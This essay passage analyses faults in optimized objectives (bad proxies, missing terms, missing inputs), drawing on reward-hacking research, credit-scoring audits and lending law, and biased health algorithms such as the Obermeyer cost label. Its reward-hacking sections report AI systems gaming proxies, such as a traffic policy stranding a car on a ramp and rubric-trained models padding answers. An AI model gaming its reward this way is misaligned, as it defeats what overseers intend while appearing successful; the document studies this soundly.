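None of this applies when the measurement error is independent random noise, in which case more inputs generally help. There is also usually a better option than dropping an input. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) keeps the input and models the error. Its diabetes example assumes that uninsured people get a diagnosis only once their symptoms are more severe, and estimates the underlying illness on that basis. The clinic could likewise divide each villager's predicted spending by 0.7, but it has to know that number. If villagers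 really get 90% of the spending, dividing by 0.7 overstates their need by 29%.

Adding the missing variable fixes an omission, as long as a missing term goes into the score and a missing input goes into the model's inputs. When cost is a bad proxy, though, adding postcode to the inputs can make the model's cost predictions more accurate but its decisions worse. The clinic can't detect this by checking accuracy.

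### A correlation that optimization breaks

A proxy can also work well for everyone until a system starts to optimize it. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, so average speed looks like a good proxy for commute time. But suppose 20 cars are on a motorway and one is waiting on the ramp to join. If it merges, all 21 slow to 40 mph. If it never merges, the others continue at 50 mph, and the average across all 21 cars is 47.6 mph. A system that controls the waiting car can therefore raise the average by keeping it on the ramp.

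*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on such cases. The definition starts from a base policy, which is an existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is a reward that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. It is hackable if fully optimizing it leaves the true reward lower than it is under the base policy. Because the correlation is defined only over the base policy's behavior, it may not hold when a system behaves differently.

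They also prove a limit on the damage:

$$G_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{G_{\text{proxy}} - D\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}$$

Here $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ are the amounts by which a new policy raises the average true reward and the average proxy above the base policy's, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. $D$, the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence, measures how far the new policy strays from the situations and actions common under the base policy. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the average proxy rises by one standard deviation. If $D$ is 1, the average true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If $D$ is 2 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is $-0.25$, which no longer guarantees an improvement.

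This suggests maximizing the proxy minus a penalty for straying. Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties of this kind. In three of their simulations the median true reward, where closer to zero is better, was:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with the best penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
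| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In traffic and glucose control, the best penalty closed more than four fifths of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, it closed about a fifth. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and staying near familiar behavior gives a system no reason to reduce a harm its objective omits. But this is only one simulation, and the penalty did well on the glucose proxy even though that proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, training the system to do well under the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

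*Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that, for language models, misjudging the best answers does far more harm than misjudging poor ones, because training moves the model towards whatever scores highest. With such errors, results can look acceptable under light training and then collapse under heavier training. So the number of mistakes a reward model makes is a poor guide to the harm they will cause. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that measures that account for each error's effect on training typically predict the trained model's performance better.

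### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

The traffic trick comes from an earlier paper comparing kinds of misspecification, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). It uses nine flawed rewards, of three types, in simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. A misweighting includes the right variables but gives them the wrong relative weights. An ontological error uses different variables to capture the same concept, such as speed in place of commute time. A scope error measures the right thing over too small an area, such as speed near one junction.

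| Type | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the models grew, and in four of those five, the fall came with a sudden change in behavior. Small traffic models let the waiting car merge, while large ones stopped it on the ramp. Someone extrapolating from the small models would have missed this change.

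Nine cases are too few to show whether ontological errors are worse than misweighting. If type made no difference, a split at least as uneven as one in four against three in four would arise by chance about half the time. The results also depend on how each system got stronger. In Riverraid, giving too little weight to smooth movement appeared harmless when model sizes were compared, but longer training on that reward eventually lowered the true reward.

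The classification also hides omissions. One of the COVID rewards covers health and the economy but ignores political cost, and Pan and colleagues classify it as ontological. I would call this a missing term, because political cost isn't another way of measuring health. Larger models imposed restrictions before visible signs of infection, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but might have provoked unrest. In the glucose simulation, Pan and colleagues take the viewpoint of a patient with little money, so cost is the true objective and health risk is the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health risk as the true objective and cost as the proxy.

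Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their behavior with that of a trusted policy. On the reward without political cost, one of their three detectors did slightly worse than guessing and another did well. Each detector did poorly on at least one of the five tasks, so a team would have needed to know which one to trust.

### What later work on large models found

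Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew. Later evidence is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger coding agents tend to have a smaller gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests, though the gap never reaches zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that larger models hack less, but the lowest rate, at 32 billion parameters with the better of two reward designs, was still 11.9%. Greater capability seems to reduce hacking most when the reward is already fairly good.

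Research on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for judging an answer, is more useful for telling the two faults apart. An AI verifier marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted total becomes the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examine separately whether the verifier misapplies the rubric, which makes it a bad proxy, and whether the rubric omits things that matter. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one, and used three frontier models as reference judges.

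Better measurement fixed much of the first fault. During training, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. But when the judges compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the original model, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, and the original on 78.4% when judging the answers as a whole. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

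About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or other faults, so the rubrics favored padding. This fits an omission, but the rubrics did give a little weight to correctness and restraint, so part of the fault may be that these were weighted too low. The judges are models too, and might miss the same faults as the verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once and describe their explanation as correlational.

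Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, try to distinguish wrongly weighted criteria from missing ones and to correct both problems. They grouped the criteria for chat answers into five dimensions and found that conciseness scores fell while the total rose. To correct the weights, they put the dimensions on a common scale before averaging them equally. This raised the score on a chat benchmark late in training from 67.4 to 72.5. Averaging the raw scores equally apparently replaced one wrong weighting with another, because the dimensions with the widest spread of scores dominated, and it lowered the benchmark score to 64.8.

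To capture what the rubric lacked, Xia and colleagues took a reward model fitted to overall preferences, removed the part that the rubric already explained, and added the rest as an extra dimension. This raised the benchmark score to 79.6. But the preference model alone reached 77.1, so most of the gain came simply from having a second source of judgment. They tested this only on chat.

A proxy can also fail because of how it combines its criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes answers that miss the main decision but earn the points back with material nobody asked for. Combining the same criteria differently recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness.

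### Is every omission a bad proxy?

Every omission is also a bad proxy for total utility, so separating the two may seem unnecessary. The clinic wants $H - T$ and scores $H$. In the equation from Rambachan and colleagues, $H$ is then the measured outcome, $H - T$ the outcome of interest, and $T$ the measurement error. If villagers travel further, the error differs by group, and the omission becomes label bias. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), similarly treats every reward as a lossy compression of a richer objective. One could also call a bad proxy an omission, since spending understates villagers' need because it leaves out access to care. Mikhaeil and colleagues point out that their formula for the error from a proxy outcome resembles the one for omitted-variable bias, the error in a regression that leaves out a relevant variable.

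The algebra is correct, and a bad proxy and an omission have the same mathematical form. But it applies only if somebody can already write down total utility. Somebody has to think of travel and measure it before they can compute $T$ as a measurement error, and that is most of the work of finding the omission.

A bad proxy and an omission also need different remedies. The long bus ride keeps villagers away from doctors, which lowers their recorded spending, and it takes up a day whenever they do go. Suppose the clinic replaces spending with a flawless measure of need. More villagers then get places, as they should, but the omission does more harm because more of them spend a day a week on the bus.

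Detecting a bad proxy also takes different data from detecting an omission. The clinic could find the bias in spending by comparing it with a second measure of need, which it probably already has in its diagnoses and test results. To learn how much of a burden the journey is, it has to collect new data, and somebody has to suggest what to collect.

Different people can also see each fault. Villagers feel the journey, but an analyst has to compare groups to find the figure of 1.43. The driver stuck on the ramp is one exception, because a bad proxy harms him and he will notice very quickly. But he can't tell whether the system measures traffic flow badly or has no term for his journey at all. People who reliably report a harm may be poor at diagnosing the fault, so whoever receives the report still has to diagnose it.

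One practical test is to imagine a perfect measure of whatever the objective names. If the harm would disappear, the proxy is bad, and if it would remain, a term is missing or has the wrong weight. Mahmoud and colleagues came close to running this test when they improved the verifier and found that the padding remained. Finding one fault in a system doesn't rule out others.

| Fault | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
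|---|---|---|---|
| Missing term | The score rises while something outside it gets worse | Ask those who bear the effects what has changed, then measure it as the score rises | Add the term to the objective, or limit what the system may change |
| Missing input | People who look alike on paper have very different outcomes | Collect the fact for a sample and see whether it improves predictions of the true outcome | Give the model the fact, or let someone who knows the case overrule it |
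| Missing context | Similar cases have conflicting judgments | Have several people judge the same cases again, noting who they are and what they assume | Record the context and use it, or collect the judgments again |
| Bad proxy | Groups with equal scores have unequal need, or the score and the outcome part under optimization | Compare groups on a second measure, and recheck the correlation on the optimized system's own behavior | Measure the concept better, model the error, or keep the system near familiar behavior |
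| Wrong weight | One part of the objective improves while another part declines | Track each part separately and vary the weights | Reset the weights, or change how the parts combine |

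## What credit models leave out, and who noticed

A credit model usually predicts how likely a borrower is to default, meaning to fall far behind on payments or stop paying. The lender weighs that risk against what it stands to gain or lose. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $4,000, the lender breaks even at a default risk of 20%, so it approves applicants below that level and rejects those above it.

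Default is a better target than the clinic's medical spending, because it is close to what the lender cares about and is usually recorded. But the model can still lack inputs that bear on repayment, such as years of rent paid on time, the flow of money through a bank account, or any borrowing history. Its objective can also lack a term for the loan's effect on the borrower, in which case someone who skips meals to repay every installment counts as a complete success.

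### Thin files

US lenders rely heavily on credit scores, which are calculated from records of past loans and cards. Someone who has borrowed little has a thin file, so their score reflects people with similar files more than it reflects them. Suppose half of the applicants with thin files have a default risk of 10% and the other half 40%. A lender that can't tell them apart estimates a 25% risk for each and rejects everyone, including the half it would have profited from. If the two risks were 5% and 25%, the average would be 15%, and the same lender would approve everyone. A thin file therefore isn't always bad for its owner, but it hurts reliable borrowers when the average risk of people with similar files is above the lender's cut-off.

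In *How Costly is Noise?*, the economists Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how much this matters for US mortgages. They combined credit reports for 50 million anonymized people with property records and data on income, ethnicity and lenders. Nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so they looked at whether rejected applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. They first checked that, among people who did get mortgages, those who defaulted on other debts were also more likely to default on the mortgage.

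Credit scores predicted default less well for minority and low-income applicants. The scores' AUC, the chance that they rank a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, was 7% to 9% lower for these groups. Blattner and Nelson found similar results with a second method, which used the extra loans that banks make just before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities. Whether borrowers repaid those loans shows how risky applicants near the cut-off are. From this, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants.

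A better algorithm would not have narrowed the gap much. Training a separate model for each group, or giving minority borrowers more weight in training, barely changed it, even with machine learning models that used hundreds of facts from each credit report. Differences in the credit files, including how little information some contained, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no record of default, and might partly arise because some groups' defaults are harder to predict from any data.

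In a simulation, making credit scores equally precise for everyone cut disparities in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants came from correcting inefficient rejections, where the loan was worth making given the applicant's true risk. This is evidence that missing inputs matter a lot, but the simulation assumes the added precision and doesn't identify which data would supply it.

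### Adding rent and cash-flow data

Rent and bank-account records are the obvious candidates for information that credit models leave out. In 2019 the research organization FinRegLab tested data from six non-bank financial companies and found that measures based on bank accounts generally predicted default about as well as traditional credit scores. They also helped distinguish the risks of borrowers with similar scores. In 2021 Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys US mortgages, looked at applicants who had not recently owned a home and whom its software had not approved. Counting their rent payments would have led the software to approve 17% of them. That figure does not measure how many of them would repay a mortgage.

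Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, ran a trial of other data for applicants with little or no credit history whom it would otherwise have rejected. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), these applicants could share their history of buying Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file, and those approved got a limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the trial after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. The trial's design, which regulators call a second look, was sensible because the bank used the extra data only for people it was about to reject, so the data couldn't cause anyone to be denied.

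That protection matters because new data can also count against people. Payday lenders typically don't report loans that borrowers pay off, but unpaid payday loans often appear on credit reports. A borrower who repays ten of these loans and misses the eleventh can have a file that shows only the missed one. Rent data would have the same fault if landlords reported only missed payments. *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, November 2026) covered a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices.

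Thin files also perpetuate themselves, because a person who can't get credit can't build a record of repaying it. Disparities in lending therefore lead to disparities in later data. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis. If a lender waits for the missing inputs to accumulate, its own rejections may prevent that from happening.

### The borrower's own welfare

Default harms borrowers as well as lenders, so a model that avoids defaults partly protects borrowers. US card issuers must also consider an applicant's ability to pay, which restores a little of what the learned objective omits. Lenders' and borrowers' interests diverge on loans that borrowers repay with great hardship, and on loans that would help the borrower a lot but lose the lender a little money.

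Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, show what it would take to put the missing term back. They give each person two numbers. One is $p$, the expected profit from approving that person, and the other is $w$, the change in that person's welfare. The decision-maker chooses a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and approves everyone for whom

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\, w \ \ge\ 0.$$

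Suppose one applicant would bring the lender $100 but end up $300 worse off, while another would cost the lender $50 but end up $200 better off. With $\alpha = 0$, the lender considers only profit, so it approves the first and rejects the second. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the first applicant's total is $70 - 90 = -20$ and the second's is $-35 + 60 = 25$, so the decisions reverse. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the rule gives the best available combinations of profit and welfare. Each further dollar of profit the lender gives up adds less welfare than the one before.

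In practice the lender has only estimates of $p$ and $w$. The combined objective then falls short of its best value by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat p - p| + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat w - w|,$$

where the hats mark estimates. If the average error is $20 for profit and $200 for welfare, the bound is $20 per applicant at $\alpha = 0$ and $74 at $\alpha = 0.3$. Giving welfare more weight therefore makes it more important to measure welfare well. The errors do less damage when profit and welfare tend to rise together, because the accurate profit score then helps with decisions about welfare.

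How this would turn out in lending is an open question. Harmful loans are one of the paper's motivating examples, but its data concern abalone fishing and about 40,000 YouTube videos. For the videos, accepting an almost negligible loss of engagement would have raised average quality substantially. A lender that makes its money from borrowers in difficulty might have to give up much more. The method also starts from some estimate of $w$, and lenders don't record whether a customer went without heating to make a payment, so somebody has to ask the borrowers.

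### The Apple Card complaints

People did complain about the Apple Card, and a regulator with access to the bank's data investigated. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the card in August 2019, and Goldman decided who got credit and how much. On November 7 a technology entrepreneur began posting on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses generally jointly own what they acquire during the marriage. Banking Dive identifies him as the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson and reports that his wife had the higher credit score. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference, and the bank made new cardholders wait six months for a higher limit. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap between himself and his wife.

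Hansson told Bloomberg, "It's not a gender-discrimination intent but it is a gender-discrimination outcome." Within days the bank had reviewed both couples' files, raised the women's limits to match their husbands', and dropped the six-month wait.

The New York regulator read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on applications that nearly 400,000 New Yorkers submitted between the card's launch and the first complaints. It found no violation, either through deliberate discrimination or through neutral policies with unequal effects, and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator of discrimination. In every case the bank identified lawful factors, such as income, existing debts or missed payments.

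The complainants shared a belief that couples who share their finances should get the same terms. The New York State Department of Financial Services calls this a common misconception. It found that the spouses typically had different credit scores and histories. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. The Apple Card made such differences more visible because it didn't allow authorized users, people who can spend on someone else's account without a credit check of their own. A spouse who would have shared an account at another bank had to apply alone.

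The complaint failed as an accusation of illegal discrimination, but it was largely right that something was missing from the data. A credit file belongs to one person, so it can't show that two people have paid a mortgage together for ten years if only one of them signed for it. The bank did let applicants include a spouse's income, but the application still left out the couple's shared repayment history.

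It is less clear whether anyone should fix this. If shared finances help to predict repayment, they are a missing input, which the bank could check by testing them. The regulator's regression couldn't settle that, because it compared men and women with similar files and didn't test what a fuller file would predict. If the couples meant that spouses deserve equal access to credit whatever the predictions show, they were describing a missing term. There is also a good reason to keep files separate. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s, lenders typically made women find a male co-signer, and the law now forbids lenders to consider marital status. Counting a husband's finances would raise some women's limits and lower those of women whose husbands handle money badly.

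The couples noticed because, unlike most applicants, they could compare two results for what they thought of as one set of finances. The complaints to the regulator came less than three months after launch, and almost all the people who made them did so because their earlier applications had gone well and this result surprised them. Someone with a thin credit file who expects a rejection has less reason to complain about one, and Blattner and Nelson find that scores are noisiest for minority and low-income applicants.

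The companies changed customer service more than the model. Besides dropping the waiting period, they published an explanation of how the bank sets credit terms and started a scheme that gives some rejected applicants steps towards approval, such as paying on time and reducing debts. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled in the scheme, and nearly 5,000 had got the card. These changes do not add household finances to applicants' files.

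### Omitted variables in an audit

The New York regression compared people with equivalent credit characteristics. The result of any such audit depends on which characteristics it includes, and omitting a relevant one can bias the result in either direction. This problem is separate from a variable missing from the lender's model.

Suppose a lender denies 30% of applicants with high debts and 10% of those with low debts, regardless of group. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B have high debts, the lender denies 14% of A and 22% of B. An auditor without data on debts finds a gap of 8 percentage points, which disappears when the auditor compares applicants with similar debts. Now suppose that 60% of A and 20% of B have high debts, and that the lender adds 8 points to B's denial rate at each debt level. Both groups end up with a denial rate of 22%, so the auditor finds no gap without data on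 debts. Comparing applicants with similar debts shows that the lender denies B 8 points more often.

The best-known real case is a 1996 study of Boston mortgages by Munnell and co-authors at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Public data showed that lenders rejected minority applicants far more often than white ones, but left out credit history and other factors lenders consider. The researchers asked lenders for 38 more variables. With these included, the gap in denial rates shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 8. Critics later argued about errors in the data and variables that were still missing.

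An auditor who controls for every available variable can hide a disparity. Suppose a bank gives a $10,000 limit to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and $4,000 to everyone else, and that 70% of husbands and 40% of wives have signed one. Husbands then get $8,200 on average and wives $6,400. An auditor who controls for mortgages finds no gap, because husbands and wives with the same mortgage status get the same limit. The $1,800 difference may be fair if signing a mortgage predicts repayment, but if it doesn't, the audit has missed an unjustified disparity.

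Jung and co-authors call the second mistake included-variable bias, and propose a way to avoid both. The auditor first uses every available fact to estimate each person's risk, then compares groups at equal estimated risk without controlling for anything else. In the imaginary bank, if wives and husbands are equally likely to repay, the $1,800 difference reappears. Finally, the auditor tests how strongly an unmeasured variable would have to affect the result to overturn it. The researchers demonstrated the method on police stops in New York City. In lending, the method is limited because risk estimates will be noisier for people with little credit history, and the auditor may have no more data about them than the lender did.

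In 2021, the news organization The Markup analyzed more than two million mortgage applications from 2019 and found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with similar financial characteristics. Industry groups, including the American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association, objected that the analysis left out credit scores, which the government removes from the data it publishes. The Markup replied that federal regulators do have the scores and still found disparities after accounting for them. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, made the same claim about mortgage denials as of 2023.

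The industry's objection is reasonable, but controlling for the credit score doesn't give a neutral answer either. Suppose two people are equally likely to repay, but one has a thin credit file and so gets a lower score and is turned down. An audit that controls for the score would count that rejection as fully explained by the score. It can show whether lenders treat people with the same score alike, but not whether people who are equally likely to repay have the same chance of a loan, which is what someone studying missing inputs needs to know.

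### Disparate impact under Regulation B

Under US law, a neutral policy has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group without an adequate business reason. The concept fits thin files well because a lender that uses the same incomplete data for everybody does not intentionally treat anyone differently. For decades, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognized disparate impact through an "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, has now removed that test. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the final rule is dated April 22, 2026, and the agency now holds that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability at all. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had never taken this view before and that most of the roughly 64,500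 public comments opposed the change.

The rule took effect on July 21 and was still in force in early December. Fair housing groups and two firms that test lending models had sued in May but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027, and the dispute is likely to reach the Supreme Court eventually. The article says the CFPB could well win there because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit on October 29.

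States can still set their own rules, and New Jersey has adopted one on disparate impact. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the industry's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. That is a real difficulty, since a lender that must avoid unequal results has to pay attention to race to check for them. But under the revised Regulation B, a federal finding of discrimination depends on intent, which a missing input rarely involves, so lenders who never look for missing inputs now face less legal risk if someone else finds one.

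The CFPB also reduced the data outsiders can analyze. Under a rule of May 1, 2026, its database of small-business lending will no longer include reasons for denials or loan prices.

### Whether a denial notice can reveal what is missing

The April changes to Regulation B did not affect the duty to give reasons to rejected applicants. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a written denial must include either specific reasons or notice of the right to get them. An applicant who receives only the notice has 60 days to ask for the reasons. If a credit report or similar record contributed to the denial, the lender must also name the company that supplied it. However, an applicant's rights over a rent history depend on how the lender got it, according to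 PYMNTS.

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms and AI. The second, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), describes the notices as a tool for preventing and identifying discrimination. In May 2025 the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, according to the lists in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The underlying regulation still requires specific reasons.

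Those reasons can't directly name a variable that the model never had. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that, when a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons "relate only to those factors actually scored in the system". One approved way to choose them is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely passed. For example, a renter might get 20 points for length of credit history where those people average 60, 30 for existing debts where they average 42, and 45 for income where they average 50. The lender would list credit history and debts, where she falls furthest short. Her eight years of rent payments earn no points and have no average to compare against, so the lender can't list them.

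The interpretation also bars a lender from giving missing information as its reason if it had enough information to decide anyway. This safeguard makes sense, because lenders could otherwise cite incomplete paperwork to hide the real reason. But it also means that a lender who suspects it has too little data to judge someone can't give that as the reason.

An applicant may still notice what a credit model left out. A renter who has paid her landlord every month for eight years may read "length of credit history" on her denial notice and conclude that the model left out her rent payments. But she is guessing, because the notice covers only the main reasons for the denial, and rent might have been in the model and helped her. The lender also needn't explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even when the problem is that she moved recently. The interpretation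 adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. That is probably true for applicants trying to improve their scores, but finding an omission requires the full list of what the model used.

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and to let them correct errors. A renter could then see that her rent isn't included. But the right to correct errors might not help her, since all the data listed could be accurate.

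None of these rules would do much to expose the models' other omission, the borrower's own welfare. Federal law entitles applicants to reasons when a lender turns them down, but not when it approves them on worse terms than they expected, so Hansson's wife had no right to an explanation of her limit. A borrower who gets the loan she asked for and then goes without heating to repay it has no right to one either. Loans that harm the people who repay them all begin with an approval, which a lender can give without explanation, simply by handing over the money.

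## Health algorithms with wrong labels or missing conditions, and who found them

Unlike a borrower, who knows that a lender made a decision, a patient passed over for extra care may not know that anyone considered her for it or that a score determined the outcome. Four well-documented cases from the US and the UK differ in how much the affected people could see and in who found the fault.

### Cost in place of illness

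Many US health systems run programmes like the hypothetical clinic's, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments for patients with complex needs. They use commercial risk scores to help choose patients, and by industry estimates they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used tools. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input.

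The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score. Yet the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Black patients could be sicker at the same score and still have similar costs because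 they cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this a well-known case of label bias.

In a simulation, the researchers took the group above the 97th percentile and replaced its healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below that threshold, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These swaps used the illnesses that patients actually had that year, which no model could know in advance, so the figure measures the disparity better than it predicts what a repair would achieve. A second experiment, which changed only the label and kept the type of inputs and the training method fixed, is a more realistic guide to the effect of a repair.

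| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for less of the hospital's future spending, which matters somewhat because one aim of the programme was to save money.

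The doctors corrected very little of the problem, even though they knew their patients and made many of the final enrollment decisions. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. If the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

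After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, the new label was still experimental, and the maker and the researchers hoped to build it into a later version.

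The researchers could find the fault because they had the scores, inputs, target and medical records for the same people, which Obermeyer and colleagues describe as a rare opportunity. Patients had none of this data and, like the clinic's patients, saw only their own cases. They also had nowhere to report a nurse who never called, whereas they could have reported a suspected vaccine side effect.

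Patients might have predicted the fault, though. They know about the reasons for lower spending, which include transport, jobs, childcare and distrust of doctors. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that the US spends less on Black patients with the same needs. A panel of patients who learned that the score predicted cost could plausibly have raised the objection in one meeting. Specialists could have raised it too, but when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms in 2016, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

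Checking such a suspicion may take less data than the original study used. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares the same three labels using 1,024 records, about 3% of those available, and reports that its method can identify the least biased label from a sample that small. A patients' organization could perhaps collect a thousand records from volunteers, but it would still have to know which label the hospital's algorithm used, and the volunteers might not resemble other patients.

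### Home care in Arkansas

In Arkansas, the people harmed knew about it straight away. The state's Medicaid programme, public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for carers to visit disabled people who would otherwise qualify for a nursing home (*DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2018). *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) profiles one of these people, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help getting out of bed, using the toilet and bathing.

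Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of care each person got. Before 2016 they had an electronic assessment tool but could still use their discretion, according to Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In January 2016, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' timeline, the state began to set hours with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. A nurse entered a person's assessment answers, the algorithm put the person in a group, and the group determined the hours.

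The state began cutting care within months. According to a 2016 order by the federal judge D.P. Marshall, it reduced the care of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. De Liban had sued on their behalf that May. In June the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a decision to cut a 79-year-old man's care had been reversed, and quoted De Liban's complaint that the state's assessments were inconsistent.

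Unlike the patients in the cost case, these people could compare their hours with their own earlier allocation. Cerebral palsy and Alzheimer's don't get better, so someone whose hours fell could be fairly sure that the assessment had changed rather than her condition. But she couldn't tell whether the cause was a software error, a less generous formula or a careless assessor.

According to accounts of the litigation, the vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that didn't account for diabetes problems and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The coding error mostly lowered people's care hours. Dobbs and Ledgerwood both have cerebral palsy, but this doesn't establish that the error caused their cuts. In the lawsuits, the patients supplied evidence of harm, De Liban connected their cases, and the legal process put pressure on the people who ran the system to explain how it worked.

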